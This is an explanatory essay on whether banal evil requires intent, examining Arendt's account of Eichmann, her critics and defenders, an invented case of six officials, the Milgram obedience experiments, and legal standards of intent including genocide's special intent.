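# Does Banal Evil Require Intent? Willful Ignorance, Genuine Ignorance and Moral Responsibility

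## What is the banality of evil, and what would it mean for evil to need intent?

The banality of evil is the political theorist Hannah Arendt's phrase for monstrous deeds whose doer shows no wickedness, pathology or ideological conviction, only shallowness. She applied it to Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the transport of Jews from much of Europe to the Nazi death camps. Arendt watched Eichmann in court and found no hatred or pleasure in cruelty, the sort of motives most people expect behind the worst acts. Her account left philosophers and lawyers asking more generally whether evil needs a guilty state of mind, such as an intention to harm or the knowledge of doing harm, or whether it can come from not knowing and not thinking.

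### Eichmann and Arendt's report

Eichmann, who never finished school, was a travelling salesman for an oil company in Austria when he joined the Nazi Party and the SS in 1932. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, her 1963 book on the case, Arendt traces his rise as an expert first on forced emigration and then on deportation. In Vienna he put every office that issued emigration papers under one roof, where Jewish applicants lost their property and received a passport and two weeks to leave the country, all in one visit. In January 1942 he took the minutes at the Wannsee Conference, the meeting near Berlin at which senior officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. In 1944 he moved his staff to Budapest, and in less than two months 147 trains bound for Auschwitz carried 434,351 people out of Hungary in sealed freight cars.

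Israeli agents seized Eichmann outside Buenos Aires in May 1960. His trial opened in Jerusalem the following April, on fifteen counts including crimes against the Jewish people, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The judges sentenced him to death, and Israel hanged him in 1962. Arendt, a German Jew who had fled the Nazis in 1933, covered the trial for *The New Yorker*.

Eichmann pleaded "Not guilty in the sense of the indictment" to each count, and Arendt took the odd wording seriously. She noted that he did not deny acting on purpose, but did deny acting from base motives. He also denied knowing that his deeds were criminal, since Hitler's orders had the force of law in the state he served. He said that he had never had anything against Jews and that his conscience would have troubled him only if he had disobeyed. Half a dozen psychiatrists certified him as normal. The judges thought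 he was lying about his conscience. Arendt on the whole did not, and historians have argued ever since about what he really believed.

Arendt did little to explain her famous phrase. The philosopher Christoph Menke points out in Public Seminar that, apart from the book's subtitle, it appears at the end of her account of Eichmann's hanging and once more in a Postscript of 1964. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Note on the Banality of Evil*, the novelist Mary McCarthy told her that a mutual friend thought he agreed with her but was not sure he had understood.

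Arendt defined "the banality of evil" only in 1971, in a lecture that David Luban (2011) quotes at length in *Hannah Arendt as a Theorist of International Criminal Law*. She used the phrase for what she took to be a plain fact, not a theory: evil deeds on a gigantic scale that nobody could trace to "any particularity of wickedness, pathology, or ideological conviction in the doer". She said the doer's only personal distinction was "a perhaps extraordinary shallowness". The one specific trait she could detect in him was an inability to think, which she distinguished from stupidity.

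On this definition, "banal" describes the person who does evil, not the deed. The phrase "the banality of evil" seems to describe the evil itself, and at least one prominent critic has taken Arendt to be playing down the Holocaust. Luban rejects that reading in *Arendt After Jerusalem*, a draft of a later book. Arendt's own text supports him, since she called the genocide an attack on human diversity as such, and Eichmann one of the greatest criminals of the period. Sympathetic readers also misapply the word. The Wilson Quarterly reports that the philosopher Karl Jaspers, her former teacher, advised her to make clear that "this evil, not evil per se, is banal". That limits the claim to the Nazi case but still describes the evil, rather than the person, as banal.

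Arendt used "banality" to describe one sort of perpetrator, the respectable person who worked in an office, and not every Nazi. Luban notes that when West German courts tried men who had served at Auschwitz, she called the defendants monsters and attributed their crimes to sadism.

### Thoughtlessness

The "inability to think" needs the most explaining, since Eichmann could obviously reason. He ran a complicated office, and he surprised the courtroom with a roughly correct statement of Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on rules that could hold as laws for everyone. But in Arendt's account, he could not think "from the standpoint of somebody else", a failure she calls thoughtlessness.

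Arendt heard Eichmann's thoughtlessness in the way he talked. He apologised to the court that officialese was his only language, and she concluded that he was incapable of a sentence that was not a cliché. He repeated the same stock phrases word for word in the memoirs he wrote in Argentina, to the police and in the witness box. In *The Life of the Mind*, her unfinished last work, Arendt argued that stock phrases shield the people who use them from reality, because someone who has a formula ready for an event does not have to pay attention to it.

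Two of her stories illustrate this failure. In the first, Storfer, a representative of Vienna's Jewish community who had worked with Eichmann for years, was arrested and sent to Auschwitz. Eichmann visited him there, told him that nobody could get him out, and arranged for him to sweep the gravel paths, with permission to sit on a bench with his broom. Eichmann remembered this as a normal, human encounter that had given him great inner joy. Six weeks later Storfer was dead, apparently shot. In the second story, during the police examination in Israel, Eichmann explained at length to the examining officer, Captain Avner Less, a Jew from Germany, why the SS had never promoted him beyond lieutenant colonel, evidently hoping for sympathy.

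In both stories, Eichmann knew every relevant fact, including what Auschwitz was and who Less was. But he did not see how the situation looked to the man in front of him.

This helps explain a troublesome sentence in the Postscript, where Arendt writes that Eichmann "never realized what he was doing". If she meant that he lacked information, she would be wrong, and a few lines later she grants that in principle he knew quite well what it was all about. He had the information but did not grasp its significance. Menke explains in Public Seminar that a person without thought cannot consider what he does in the light of an alternative, or from any other perspective, and so cannot judge whether it is right. Someone thoughtless in this sense can know every detail of a timetable but may not know right from wrong.

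Arendt's remarks on how common Eichmann's condition was seem to conflict. She wrote that the trouble with him was that so many were like him, and that the many were "terrifyingly normal". Yet in the Postscript she insists that it was far from commonplace. Few men at the gallows, she argues, can think only of the phrases people use at funerals. Eichmann promised his listeners that he would not forget them, as if the funeral were somebody else's. By "normal" she probably meant that he was neither mad nor perverted, which leaves open how many people are as cut off from reality as he was.

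### Radical evil and banal evil

Arendt had earlier described the Nazi crimes differently. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) she wrote of "radical evil", a phrase she borrowed from Kant, who meant by it a propensity in all human beings to put self-interest before the moral law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013), Arendt used it to mean evil that makes human beings superfluous as human beings. The camps did this by turning people into living corpses, without spontaneity or freedom. The purpose was to reinforce total control and the idea that everything is possible, rather than to serve self-interest or any other motive that others could understand. Her analysis concerned regimes and offered little on individual guilt, which became her subject only with Eichmann.

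In 1963 Arendt told Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, that she had changed her mind and no longer spoke of radical evil. She wrote that evil has no depth and spreads over the surface of the world like a fungus. The idea predates Eichmann's trial. In 1945 she had described Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, as a respectable family man, in contrast to the fanatics and adventurers around him. The next year Jaspers wrote to her, urging her to see Nazi crimes "in their total banality" and comparing them to bacteria, which can wipe out nations and remain merely bacteria. Luban suspects that she took the word "banality" from this letter. Public Seminar's *thought defying evil* (2013) traces the concepts of both radical and banal evil to the same exchange.

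Several scholars doubt that Arendt really dropped the older idea. The philosopher Peg Birmingham argues that the two belong together, because the system that makes people superfluous also produces moral thoughtlessness. Luban also thinks Arendt was mistaken to see a contradiction. They seem to be right, since one idea concerns what the regime did to its victims and the other concerns the kind of man who did it. Both ideas also bear on intent, because in neither does Arendt explain atrocity by a familiar wicked motive such as greed, envy or revenge.

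### Which evil, and which intent?

In its broad sense, "evil" covers anything bad, from a toothache or a hurricane to a harmless lie. Evil in this sense doesn't require intent, since it includes natural events. It also includes moral evil, meaning the bad things that come from moral agents, beings whose acts can be right or wrong and whom others can hold to moral demands. Even moral evil doesn't require intent as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, because the definition includes harm that results from negligence. In its narrow sense, "evil" refers only to the gravest moral wrongs and carries the strongest condemnation. The dispute about intent concerns this narrow sense, with some theorists requiring malice and others only harm that the agent could have foreseen.

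"Intent" is the more ambiguous term. If a man burns down his own warehouse for the insurance money, the money is his motive, the further reason for which he acts. His intention is to destroy the building, since that is his means of getting the money. If a night watchman is asleep inside and the owner lights the fire to kill him, the death is his purpose. If the owner wants only the money but is practically certain that the watchman will die, he acts with knowledge. If he thinks somebody may be inside and goes ahead, he is reckless, because he consciously takes an unjustified risk. If the possibility never occurs to him but would have occurred to any reasonable person, he is negligent.

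Lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires its *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". They usually rank these states, from most to least culpable, as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. In both law and everyday speech, "intent" often covers knowledge as well as purpose. In the strict sense, though, the owner who only wants his money foresees the watchman's death but does not intend it.

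Motive is not part of this ranking. A person who kills for an inheritance and a person who kills out of jealousy have different motives but the same intention. Luban observes that a lawyer might object to Arendt that criminal law therefore treats motive as irrelevant. Nobody suggested that Eichmann acted unintentionally or without knowing what would happen to his victims.

The ladder is also incomplete because it covers only factual matters, such as what the warehouse owner wants, expects or overlooks. Factual ignorance is not knowing what one is doing or what will result from it. A person can know all of that and still not know that the act is wrong, which philosophers call moral ignorance. A slaveholder who knew precisely how his slaves lived and thought the arrangement was proper would be morally ignorant.

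Someone who asks whether there can be evil without intent may be asking whether there can be evil without a wicked motive, without the aim of harm, without the knowledge that harm will follow, or without the knowledge that the act is wrong. Much of the dispute over Arendt comes from confusing these four questions. Showing that people can commit a great crime without hatred doesn't show that they can commit it without knowledge, and a person can aim at a death while being sure that it is his duty.

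### Six officials and one order

An invented case helps distinguish the four. An official in a transport ministry receives an order for a train. The train will take a thousand people, named on an attached list, to a camp in the east, where the guards will kill them all on the day they arrive. He signs, the train leaves, and the thousand die. The case has six versions, which differ only in what is in the official's mind. In five of them, he has ordinary moral opinions and would agree, if asked, that killing a trainload of civilians is murder.

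The hater wants the passengers dead. He signs so that they will die, and he would feel cheated if the camp let them live.

The careerist wants promotion, and he earns it by keeping the trains full and punctual. He knows that the guards will kill the passengers. Their deaths are of no use to him, because he would still be promoted if the camp housed and fed them.

The avoider suspects the truth. After a remark over lunch alarmed him, he told his secretary to file the camp's reports unread and began leaving the room when colleagues returned from the east. He could find out with one telephone call, but he avoids making it. Ignorance that a person maintains on purpose is called willful ignorance.

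The incurious official suspects nothing, though the evidence is in the papers on his desk. They show that the trains return empty, that the camp has received many times more people than it has beds for, and that nobody has ordered food for them. He has initialled every one of these papers without ever asking what they mean.

The deceived official demands reports and travels to the camp, where his superiors have prepared a model village for him, with gardens, a school and forged letters from earlier passengers. Any careful person would have been convinced. The Nazis similarly used the Theresienstadt ghetto as a showplace to mislead foreign visitors.

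The believer knows everything the hater knows, but he bears the passengers no personal grudge and takes no pleasure in their deaths. He signs so that they will die, because he thinks killing them is right.

| Official | Motive | Aims at the deaths? | Knows of the deaths? | Knows that such killing is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hater | Hatred | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The careerist | Promotion | No | Yes | Yes |
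| The avoider | Peace of mind | No | Suspects | Yes |
| The incurious official | Clearing his desk | No | No | Yes |
| The deceived official | Doing his job properly | No | No | Yes |
| The believer | Duty, as he sees it | Yes | Yes | No |

The incurious official and the deceived official have the same answers in the last three columns, but few people would want to treat them alike. Neither chose his ignorance, so both are genuinely ignorant. They differ in how they became ignorant and in what anyone could reasonably have expected them to find out, and neither the four questions nor the table covers these differences.

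Arendt's Eichmann does not exactly fit any of the six types. He resembles the careerist in working hard for his own advancement and in knowing where the trains went. He resembles the believer in thinking that he did his duty, but he picked up that view from the people around him rather than from Nazi doctrine, which on Arendt's account he never properly studied. Luban calls this type a moral chameleon, someone who equates the right with the normal. Eichmann said he lost his remaining doubts at Wannsee, when he saw the elite of the civil service competing to take the lead and felt like Pontius Pilate, free of all guilt. He never claimed to have been in the position of the avoider, the incurious official or the deceived one, who do not know what happens at the end of the line. His case can therefore test whether evil needs a wicked motive, and perhaps whether it needs the knowledge of doing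 wrong, but not whether someone can do evil without knowing the facts.

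## Did Eichmann know what he was doing?

Asking whether Eichmann knew what he was doing can mean asking whether he knew what happened to the people on his trains, believed in killing them, or knew that killing them was wrong. The evidence that he knew what happened to them is overwhelming. Historians argue mostly about what he believed. It is hardest to establish whether he knew the killing was wrong, because almost all the testimony comes from Eichmann himself.

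### What he had seen

Eichmann told the Israeli police that he had known of the killing almost from the start. In the interrogation, which the Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team reprints as *Adolf Eichmann Testimony*, he recalled that Reinhard Heydrich, head of the Security Police, summoned him in the late summer of 1941 and said that Hitler had ordered "the physical destruction of the Jews". Heydrich then sent him to Lublin to see how far the local SS chief had got. In a wood, a police captain showed him wooden huts and explained that exhaust gas from a Russian submarine engine would poison the people inside. The description fits the death camp at Belzec, though Eichmann's dates are probably a few months too early.

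Eichmann's immediate superior, Heinrich Müller of the Gestapo, next sent him to Chelmno, where Eichmann watched naked Jews climb into a closed truck. A doctor invited him to look through a peephole at the people inside, but he refused. He followed the truck to a ditch, where men threw out bodies whose limbs were still supple and a civilian pulled teeth with pliers. Müller wanted to know how long the killing took, but Eichmann couldn't say. At Minsk he saw young SS men firing into a pit full of bodies, and near Lvov he saw blood welling out of the ground like a geyser. He also visited Auschwitz two or three times.

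Eichmann had good reason to exaggerate his horror to a police officer, but no reason to claim falsely that he was there. According to Yad Vashem's *Eichmann's Trial in Jerusalem*, the police also selected 1,600 documents for the trial, most of them with his signature. *The Trial of Hannah Arendt* (Humanities, 2014) recounts that Eichmann testified in court that he knew what he was doing and talked at length about how good he was at it. Arendt didn't dispute this, but she distinguished knowing how to coordinate trains from thinking about what that amounted to.

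One detail of the interrogation supports her distinction. Driving away from Minsk, Eichmann saw the railway station at Lvov, a yellow building that commemorated sixty years of Emperor Franz Josef's reign. His parents had told him wonderful things about that period, and he told the police that seeing the station drove away the terrible thoughts he had carried from the pit.

### The case against Arendt's portrait

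In 1957, in Buenos Aires, Eichmann recorded long conversations with Willem Sassen, a Dutch Nazi and former SS journalist, and a circle of sympathisers. He presented himself as a proud fighter against the Jews. Towards the end, he told the group that he would have been satisfied if all 10.3 million Jews counted by an SS statistician had died, because then the Nazis would have destroyed an enemy. *Life* magazine printed extracts in 1960. Arendt had access to those, but not to the tapes or the full transcripts.

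The philosopher and historian Bettina Stangneth centred *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011, English translation 2014) on this material. She argues that Arendt fell into a trap, because the man on trial was "little more than a mask". Stangneth describes Eichmann as vain, ambitious and skilled at managing his reputation, and says he exaggerated his importance during the war and then played it down in Jerusalem. On this reading, Arendt mistook his stock phrases for an inability to think, when he was using them to tell his captors as little as possible.

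David Cesarani's biography *Becoming Eichmann* describes a man who did not start out as a killer or a fanatic. Eichmann picked up the idea of Jews as an enemy race in the SS intelligence service and then, by a series of choices, made himself into an organiser of genocide. Cesarani also attacks Arendt's evidence, calculating that she saw Eichmann in the witness box on four days at most, when his own lawyer was asking friendly questions, and missed the whole cross-examination. Even that much is disputed, since the historian Raul Hilberg thought she had left three days before Eichmann's testimony began. Her absence probably matters less than Cesarani suggests. Stangneth herself says that Arendt read the transcripts more thoroughly than almost anyone, and if Eichmann was acting, more hours in court would only have shown her more of the act. The more serious gap in her evidence was the record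 from Argentina.

His conduct in Hungary is evidence from the war itself. In July 1944 the Hungarian regent, Miklós Horthy, stopped the deportations and had one of Eichmann's trains turned back. A few days later Eichmann kept the leaders of Budapest's Jewish council in his office all day so they could not alert Horthy, while his men put more than a thousand of the same prisoners on another train. That autumn, after Horthy's fall, the SS and their Hungarian allies marched tens of thousands of Budapest's Jews towards the Austrian border. By then Himmler was trying to wind down the killing in the hope of a deal with the Allies, but Eichmann resisted.

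Arendt thought Eichmann resisted Himmler because of his conscience, perverted as it was. In her account, he regarded Hitler's will as the law of the land, so he saw Himmler's new orders as illegal. A fanatic would have behaved in the same way, so we can't tell from Eichmann's conduct in Hungary whether he acted from conviction or from this warped respect for law. But his conduct does count against the idea that he cared only about his career. With defeat approaching, an ambitious man would have followed Himmler, as some of Eichmann's colleagues did while they collected evidence of their own good deeds.

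Earlier records are more ambiguous. The Jerusalem court recounts in its *Eichmann Judgement* (1961) that in July 1942 the Paris office cancelled a train from Bordeaux because it had found only 150 stateless Jews to deport. Eichmann telephoned in a rage, saying that he had negotiated hard with the transport ministry, that nothing like this had ever happened to him, and that it was "a matter of prestige". He threatened to drop France from the deportations altogether. The judges quote the call to show his drive, which it does. But unless he was bluffing, a man whose chief aim was to kill Jews would hardly have threatened to leave France's Jews alone.

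That same month Eichmann's subordinate in Paris asked him what to do with 4,000 children whom the police had separated from their parents. Ten days later, in a phone call, Eichmann decided that transports of children could "roll" as soon as trains to occupied Poland were running again. The note of the call records no hatred or hesitation. It shows him deciding a question that his subordinate had left to him, which contradicts his claim to have been a small cog.

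Critics have also questioned Arendt's claim that half a dozen psychiatrists certified Eichmann as normal. Michael Selzer, who published a study of Eichmann's personality tests in 1977, says in a reader's comment that the police psychologist, Dr Kulcsar, believed he was the only specialist who had examined Eichmann. Kulcsar sent one of the tests to its inventor without naming the subject, and the inventor reported that the subject had an insatiable urge to kill. Psychologists now put little trust in that test, so the result is weak evidence that Eichmann was a monster. The doubt about the psychiatrists is more serious, because Arendt relies on them for her claim that he showed no pathology.

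### Arendt's defenders

Luban thinks that much of this criticism attacks things Arendt never said. She denied that Eichmann was stupid, credited him with a talent for organising and negotiating, and rejected the excuse that he was a cog. His initiative doesn't refute her either, because she never thought his obedience was passive. In her account, he identified his own will with Hitler's and did whatever he supposed Hitler would approve of. Luban compares him, without suggesting moral equivalence, to an ambitious corporate manager who carries out the chief executive's wishes without waiting for orders. Such a manager can show great initiative and still sincerely say that he was only following instructions.

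Luban responds to the Sassen tapes by arguing that Eichmann adapted himself to whatever company he was in. Among Nazis he was a fanatic, and in an Israeli prison he wrote a memoir lamenting that he had served false gods. Luban suggests that neither version was the real one. Even with Sassen, Eichmann also called himself a little cog and denied being a murderer. This reading explains why his stories contradict each other, but it doesn't explain everything he told Sassen. Sassen hoped to revive Nazism by discrediting the figure of six million dead. Eichmann would have helped him if he had only wanted to please his listeners, but he spoiled the project by boasting about the scale of the murder.

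Two scholars argued publicly about Eichmann's beliefs in 2014. The intellectual historian Richard Wolin reviewed Stangneth's book in *The Banality of Evil* (2014) and judged that it had refuted Arendt's thesis. The political theorist Seyla Benhabib replied in *The New York Times* that Eichmann was banal "precisely because he was a fanatical anti-Semite". Wolin objected in *Thoughtlessness Revisited* that this went far beyond Arendt, who had said in a 1964 interview that she didn't believe ideology played much of a role.

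Benhabib argues in *Richard Wolin on Arendt's "Banality of Evil" Thesis* that an ideology fits every piece of evidence into a scheme that nothing can disprove, so the person who holds it stops noticing other points of view. Eichmann could therefore be both a convinced anti-Semite and thoughtless, and his conviction was part of what kept him from thinking. This is psychologically plausible and explains the Sassen tapes better than Arendt's own account. But in her 1971 definition, Arendt wrote that nobody could trace the deeds to "ideological conviction in the doer", so Benhabib defends the claim that Eichmann was thoughtless by giving up part of the claim that he was banal. She had already conceded, in *Identity, Perspective and Narrative in Hannah Arendt's Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1996), that Arendt's wording was "greatly misleading".

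Wolin also complained that calling Eichmann banal makes the Holocaust banal, and Benhabib, like Luban, answered that the word describes the perpetrator and not the deed. Wolin made a better argument in his last reply, *Arendt, Banality, and Benhabib*. He pointed out that tens of millions of people are thoughtless and very few of them organise a genocide, so thoughtlessness explains little by itself. He asked whether it explains anything about the Hutus who killed 800,000 people in Rwanda in under three months. Arendt's defenders can reply that she had the regime in mind as well as the man. But then the regime's ideology must be much of the explanation, and she had given ideology only a minor role in her account of Eichmann.

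Judging by the evidence from Argentina, Eichmann was closer to the believer among the six officials than Arendt thought. He also resembled the careerist, most clearly in the telephone call about Bordeaux.

### Did he know it was wrong?

A believer in the cause might still know that he is doing wrong, and Eichmann left contradictory evidence about this. Under interrogation, he said he had told Müller and several colleagues that shooting women and children was terrible and "not a solution", and had begged Müller to send someone stronger to watch. This sounds like conscience, but the reason he claimed to have given at the time was the effect on the men doing the shooting. It was bringing up young Germans as sadists, he said, and "they are our own people".

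Arendt found one episode that looks like ordinary moral feeling. In the autumn of 1941 Eichmann could have sent an early transport to Riga or Minsk, where the SS would have shot the passengers. He sent it instead to the ghetto at Lodz, where he knew that nobody had yet prepared for mass killing. She concluded that his conscience had worked normally for about four weeks and then reversed. After that, in a phrase that Luban quotes, his circumstances made it "well-nigh impossible" for him to recognise his crimes as wrong. She thought that evil no longer felt like a temptation in a state that had made murder a duty. If anything, people were tempted to spare others, and Eichmann's squeamishness became a weakness for him to overcome.

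His remarks on Kant at the trial suggest the opposite. Eichmann quoted the categorical imperative, then said that he had stopped living by it once he was in charge of carrying out the Final Solution, that he had known this, and that he had consoled himself with the thought that he was no longer master of his own deeds. The historian Deborah Lipstadt reads his appeal to Kant as a confession that he always knew he was doing wrong. Stangneth thinks it was a lie, and Arendt took it as a real clue to his warped idea of duty.

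The other evidence is no stronger. Eichmann's wife recalled that in 1952, when she showed him German newspapers that described him as a mass murderer, he exclaimed that they had gone mad and that he was no murderer. Luban points out that she told this to *Paris Match* ten years later, when she had good reason to protect him. Eichmann's flight and false name prove only that he expected to be punished, and someone can expect punishment and still think it unjust. The record doesn't settle whether Eichmann knew he was doing wrong, and Arendt was too confident that he could hardly have known.

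### If Eichmann was a poor example

Many writers who reject Arendt's portrait of Eichmann keep her concept of banal evil. The historian Christopher Browning, for example, thought it fitted many perpetrators but not Eichmann. His *Ordinary Men* (1992) is a study of a reserve police battalion, mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg, who shot tens of thousands of Jews in Poland. Before the first massacre, their commander offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen of some five hundred stepped forward. Browning attributed much of the killing to conformity, careerism and deference. Luban adds cases from elsewhere, including the Rwandan killers whom the legal scholar Mark Drumbl describes as good citizens doing what their leaders called their patriotic duty.

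The philosopher Paul Formosa goes further in *Moral Responsibility for Banal Evil* (2006) and makes the concept of banal evil independent of any real person. For him, a banal perpetrator acts from a motive that is harmless in itself, such as wanting an easy life or a promotion, and follows rules without reflecting on them. He may repeat the regime's anti-Semitism if pressed for a reason, but only as a cover story. Formosa calls this a "blind commitment", in contrast to the convinced commitment of a Hitler or a Himmler. He argues that his account holds even if Eichmann was a convinced anti-Semite, because it would still be true of Eichmann\*, a hypothetical man defined to fit the description exactly.

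This reply is enough for some purposes, such as testing the claim that no one could do great evil without a wicked motive. Anyone who makes that claim has to account for Eichmann\* if he is possible, just as an invented official can test a theory of guilt. But Arendt said she was reporting a fact, and the possibility of Eichmann\* doesn't show that anyone like him existed. Such people might be typical of those who carry out atrocities, or there might hardly ever have been one.

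Formosa grants that an opponent could accept Eichmann\* and still call him rare, and he says the real question about the Nazis is how widespread each type was. He doesn't answer it, and it would be very hard to answer. Daniel Goldhagen studied much of the same evidence as Browning on the same police battalion and concluded that the men killed because they hated Jews. Luban, who suspects banal perpetrators are plentiful, admits that a researcher would also have to find the particular set of traits Arendt described, and would probably have only anecdotes to go on.

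### What the obedience experiments add

In the summer of 1961, while Eichmann was on trial, Stanley Milgram began experiments at Yale to find out how readily ordinary people would hurt a stranger. Each volunteer believed he was helping with a study of memory. He read word pairs to a "learner" in the next room, who was really an actor, and for every mistake he had to press the next of thirty switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts. The labels rose from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and then "XXX". The actor received no shocks. In the version Milgram published first, the actor pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon afterwards stopped answering. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

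Twenty-six of the forty men, or 65 per cent, continued to 450 volts. Yale students Milgram had asked beforehand expected about one in a hundred to do so. Milgram argued that people under authority enter what he called an agentic state, in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible for what they do. He thought his results showed that Arendt's idea was closer to the truth than anyone would dare imagine.

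The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher dispute this in *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity* (2012) and related papers. They argue that the volunteers went on because they identified with the experimenter and thought his science was worth the unpleasantness. Milgram ran more than twenty versions of the experiment, and the share of volunteers who obeyed ranged from none to more than nine in ten. It fell to about a fifth when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone. Reicher, Haslam and a colleague asked people to read descriptions of the versions and judge how far each would lead a volunteer to side with the experimenter or with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions that people judged more likely to make volunteers side with the experimenter.

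Volunteers' responses to the prompts support them too. "You have no other choice" is the clearest order of the four, so if people obeyed blindly, it should be the most effective. But when the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment, every volunteer who heard that prompt refused to continue.

This is good evidence against mindless obedience, but weaker evidence for devotion to science. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz (2017) studied recordings in which Milgram's volunteers explained themselves immediately afterwards. Those who had continued to the end mostly said they were following instructions or didn't think the learner was really being harmed. Few mentioned the importance of the research. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) found in Milgram's archive that volunteers who fully believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop.

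Haslam and Reicher describe a follower who adopts the leader's goal as his own and looks for ways to advance it. He resembles Eichmann in Hungary more than Milgram's follower does, and they count this against Arendt. Luban, however, says much the same in her defence, and he thinks Milgram's kind of obedience is at best a guide to low-level perpetrators. Both sides agree that such a man acts with energy and purpose, but they disagree about whether he has ever examined that purpose. The voltage at which a volunteer stops in Milgram's experiment does not measure this.

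The experiments are also a poor guide to Eichmann's knowledge. When volunteers asked about the danger, the experimenter assured them that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage. Eichmann, however, knew that people were being killed, because he had followed the truck to the ditch at Chelmno and seen the bodies.

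## If Eichmann could not think, how could he be guilty?

Eichmann could not plead ignorance of the facts, but Arendt's explanation of his crimes seems to give him another excuse. *Arendt, Eichmann and Thoughtlessness* (Menke, Public Seminar, 2015) quotes her statement that "sheer thoughtlessness" predisposed him to become one of the greatest criminals of the period. Elsewhere she called this thoughtlessness an inability, and we do not usually condemn people for what they are unable to do.

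The difficulty has four steps:

1. Eichmann was unable to think, in Arendt's sense of examining what he was doing and seeing it from another person's standpoint.
2. Someone who cannot think in this sense cannot judge whether his acts are right or wrong.
3. Someone who cannot judge his acts does not deserve blame for them, which is why we excuse small children and people with severe mental illness.
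4. So Eichmann did not deserve blame.

Arendt thought that Eichmann deserved to hang, but she also said that he was unable to think and that moral judgment depends on thinking. These claims are consistent only if she blamed people on some unusual ground or meant something unusual by "unable". Luban reads her as changing the ground of blame, while Formosa reinterprets the inability.

### The moral idiot

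According to Big Think's *Can one do evil without being evil?*, Mary McCarthy told Arendt that if Eichmann lacked the human capacity for thought and conscience, he sounded simply like a monster, which Arendt had denied he was. McCarthy also said that a wicked heart would at least leave Eichmann some freedom, and so allow us to condemn him.

The political theorist Barry Clarke raised this worry as an objection to Arendt in *Beyond ‘The Banality of Evil’* (1980). In a passage Formosa quotes, Clarke says that Arendt portrays Eichmann as "incapable of reason and thought and will and judgment", and that such a man could hardly be culpable. The philosopher Joseph Beatty had made a similar criticism in 1976. As Formosa summarizes it, their charge is that Arendt turns Eichmann into a moral idiot, someone who cannot tell right from wrong in any circumstances.

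Tomaino (2024), in *Must Orthodoxy Be Unconsciousness?*, points out that if Eichmann's inability to think excused him, the Jews whom the SS forced to help with the deportations would still be open to blame, because they could judge what they were doing. They would have the separate excuse of coercion, but this ugly implication helps explain the anger at Arendt, who had written harshly about the Jewish councils.

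The view that Eichmann was a moral idiot also conflicts with Arendt's claim that he was normal. If normal people cannot judge right from wrong, then hardly anybody is responsible for anything.

### "Intent to do wrong"

In the Epilogue to *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt wrote that all modern legal systems assume that "intent to do wrong is necessary for the commission of a crime". She added that when someone cannot properly tell right from wrong, even if the cause is moral insanity, we feel that no crime has taken place. She thought this assumption was one of the largest issues in the trial because she believed Eichmann lacked that intent but was still guilty.

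As a statement of law, this is mostly wrong. A lawyer would reply, as Luban explains, that criminal courts ask whether the defendant meant to do what he did and knew the relevant facts. Knowledge that the act was illegal matters only for a limited group of offences, mainly regulatory breaches and crimes whose statutes expressly require it. Whether he knew it was morally wrong is not part of *mens rea*, so a burglar who sincerely believes that all property is theft is still guilty of burglary.

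Arendt's remark about moral insanity is closer to the law, since courts excuse some defendants whose mental illness leaves them unable to understand that an act is wrong. But this excuse applies only to people who lack the capacity to recognise a wrong, and someone can have that capacity without using it. Arendt never suggested that Eichmann was insane.

Luban nevertheless thinks she had noticed a real problem. He points to the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. It allows a defence to someone who acted under an order if he had a legal duty to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not "manifestly unlawful". Eichmann had his orders, and in Nazi Germany Hitler's word was law. His guilt under such a rule would depend on whether an order to murder a people is manifestly unlawful.

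In a normal country, an order to murder is obviously unlawful. Luban asks in what sense its unlawfulness is manifest when every superior supports the murder and the state conspicuously devotes its resources to it. The Rome Statute simply declares that orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are manifestly unlawful, and Luban objects that "a stipulation is no answer".

The drafters could reply that "manifestly" refers to what anyone ought to recognise, whether or not a particular defendant did. On that reading, every soldier and official has a duty under the treaty to recognise genocide as a crime, and those who fail are to blame. Blaming them is fair only if they were able to recognise it, so the argument returns to Eichmann's inability to think.

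### The special intent of genocide

Genocide is a good test of Arendt's claim because few crimes have a stricter intent requirement. The Genocide Convention of 1948 covers killing and several other acts, but only if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, in whole or in part. Lawyers call this special intent, or *dolus specialis*. It distinguishes genocide from extermination, a crime against humanity that may involve just as many deaths. The Israeli statute on crimes against the Jewish people took its definition from the Convention, so the judges in Jerusalem had to decide whether Eichmann had this intent.

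Judith Butler, in *Hannah Arendt's challenge to Adolf Eichmann*, thinks Arendt doubted that Eichmann had intentions. On Butler's reading, a person has intentions only if she reflects on her own action and on the people whose lives are bound up with hers. Eichmann did not think, so he may have had no intentions in this sense. But this sense of "intention" is far more demanding than the one used in court or in ordinary speech. A man who robs a shop intends to rob it, even if he gives little thought to the shopkeeper. Arendt reported that Eichmann did not deny acting on purpose.

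*The Power of Non-Reconciliation* (Berkowitz, 2011) makes the bolder claim that the judges found that Eichmann lacked the required state of mind. It relies on a passage in which they describe him as mainly advising and helping others to commit the crime. But that passage concerns his role, and the judges went on to say that responsibility generally increases with distance from the man who holds the weapon. They addressed intent explicitly in their verdict, convicting him of acting with intent to exterminate the Jewish people from August 1941. They acquitted him of that crime for the earlier period and treated his acts then as crimes against humanity.

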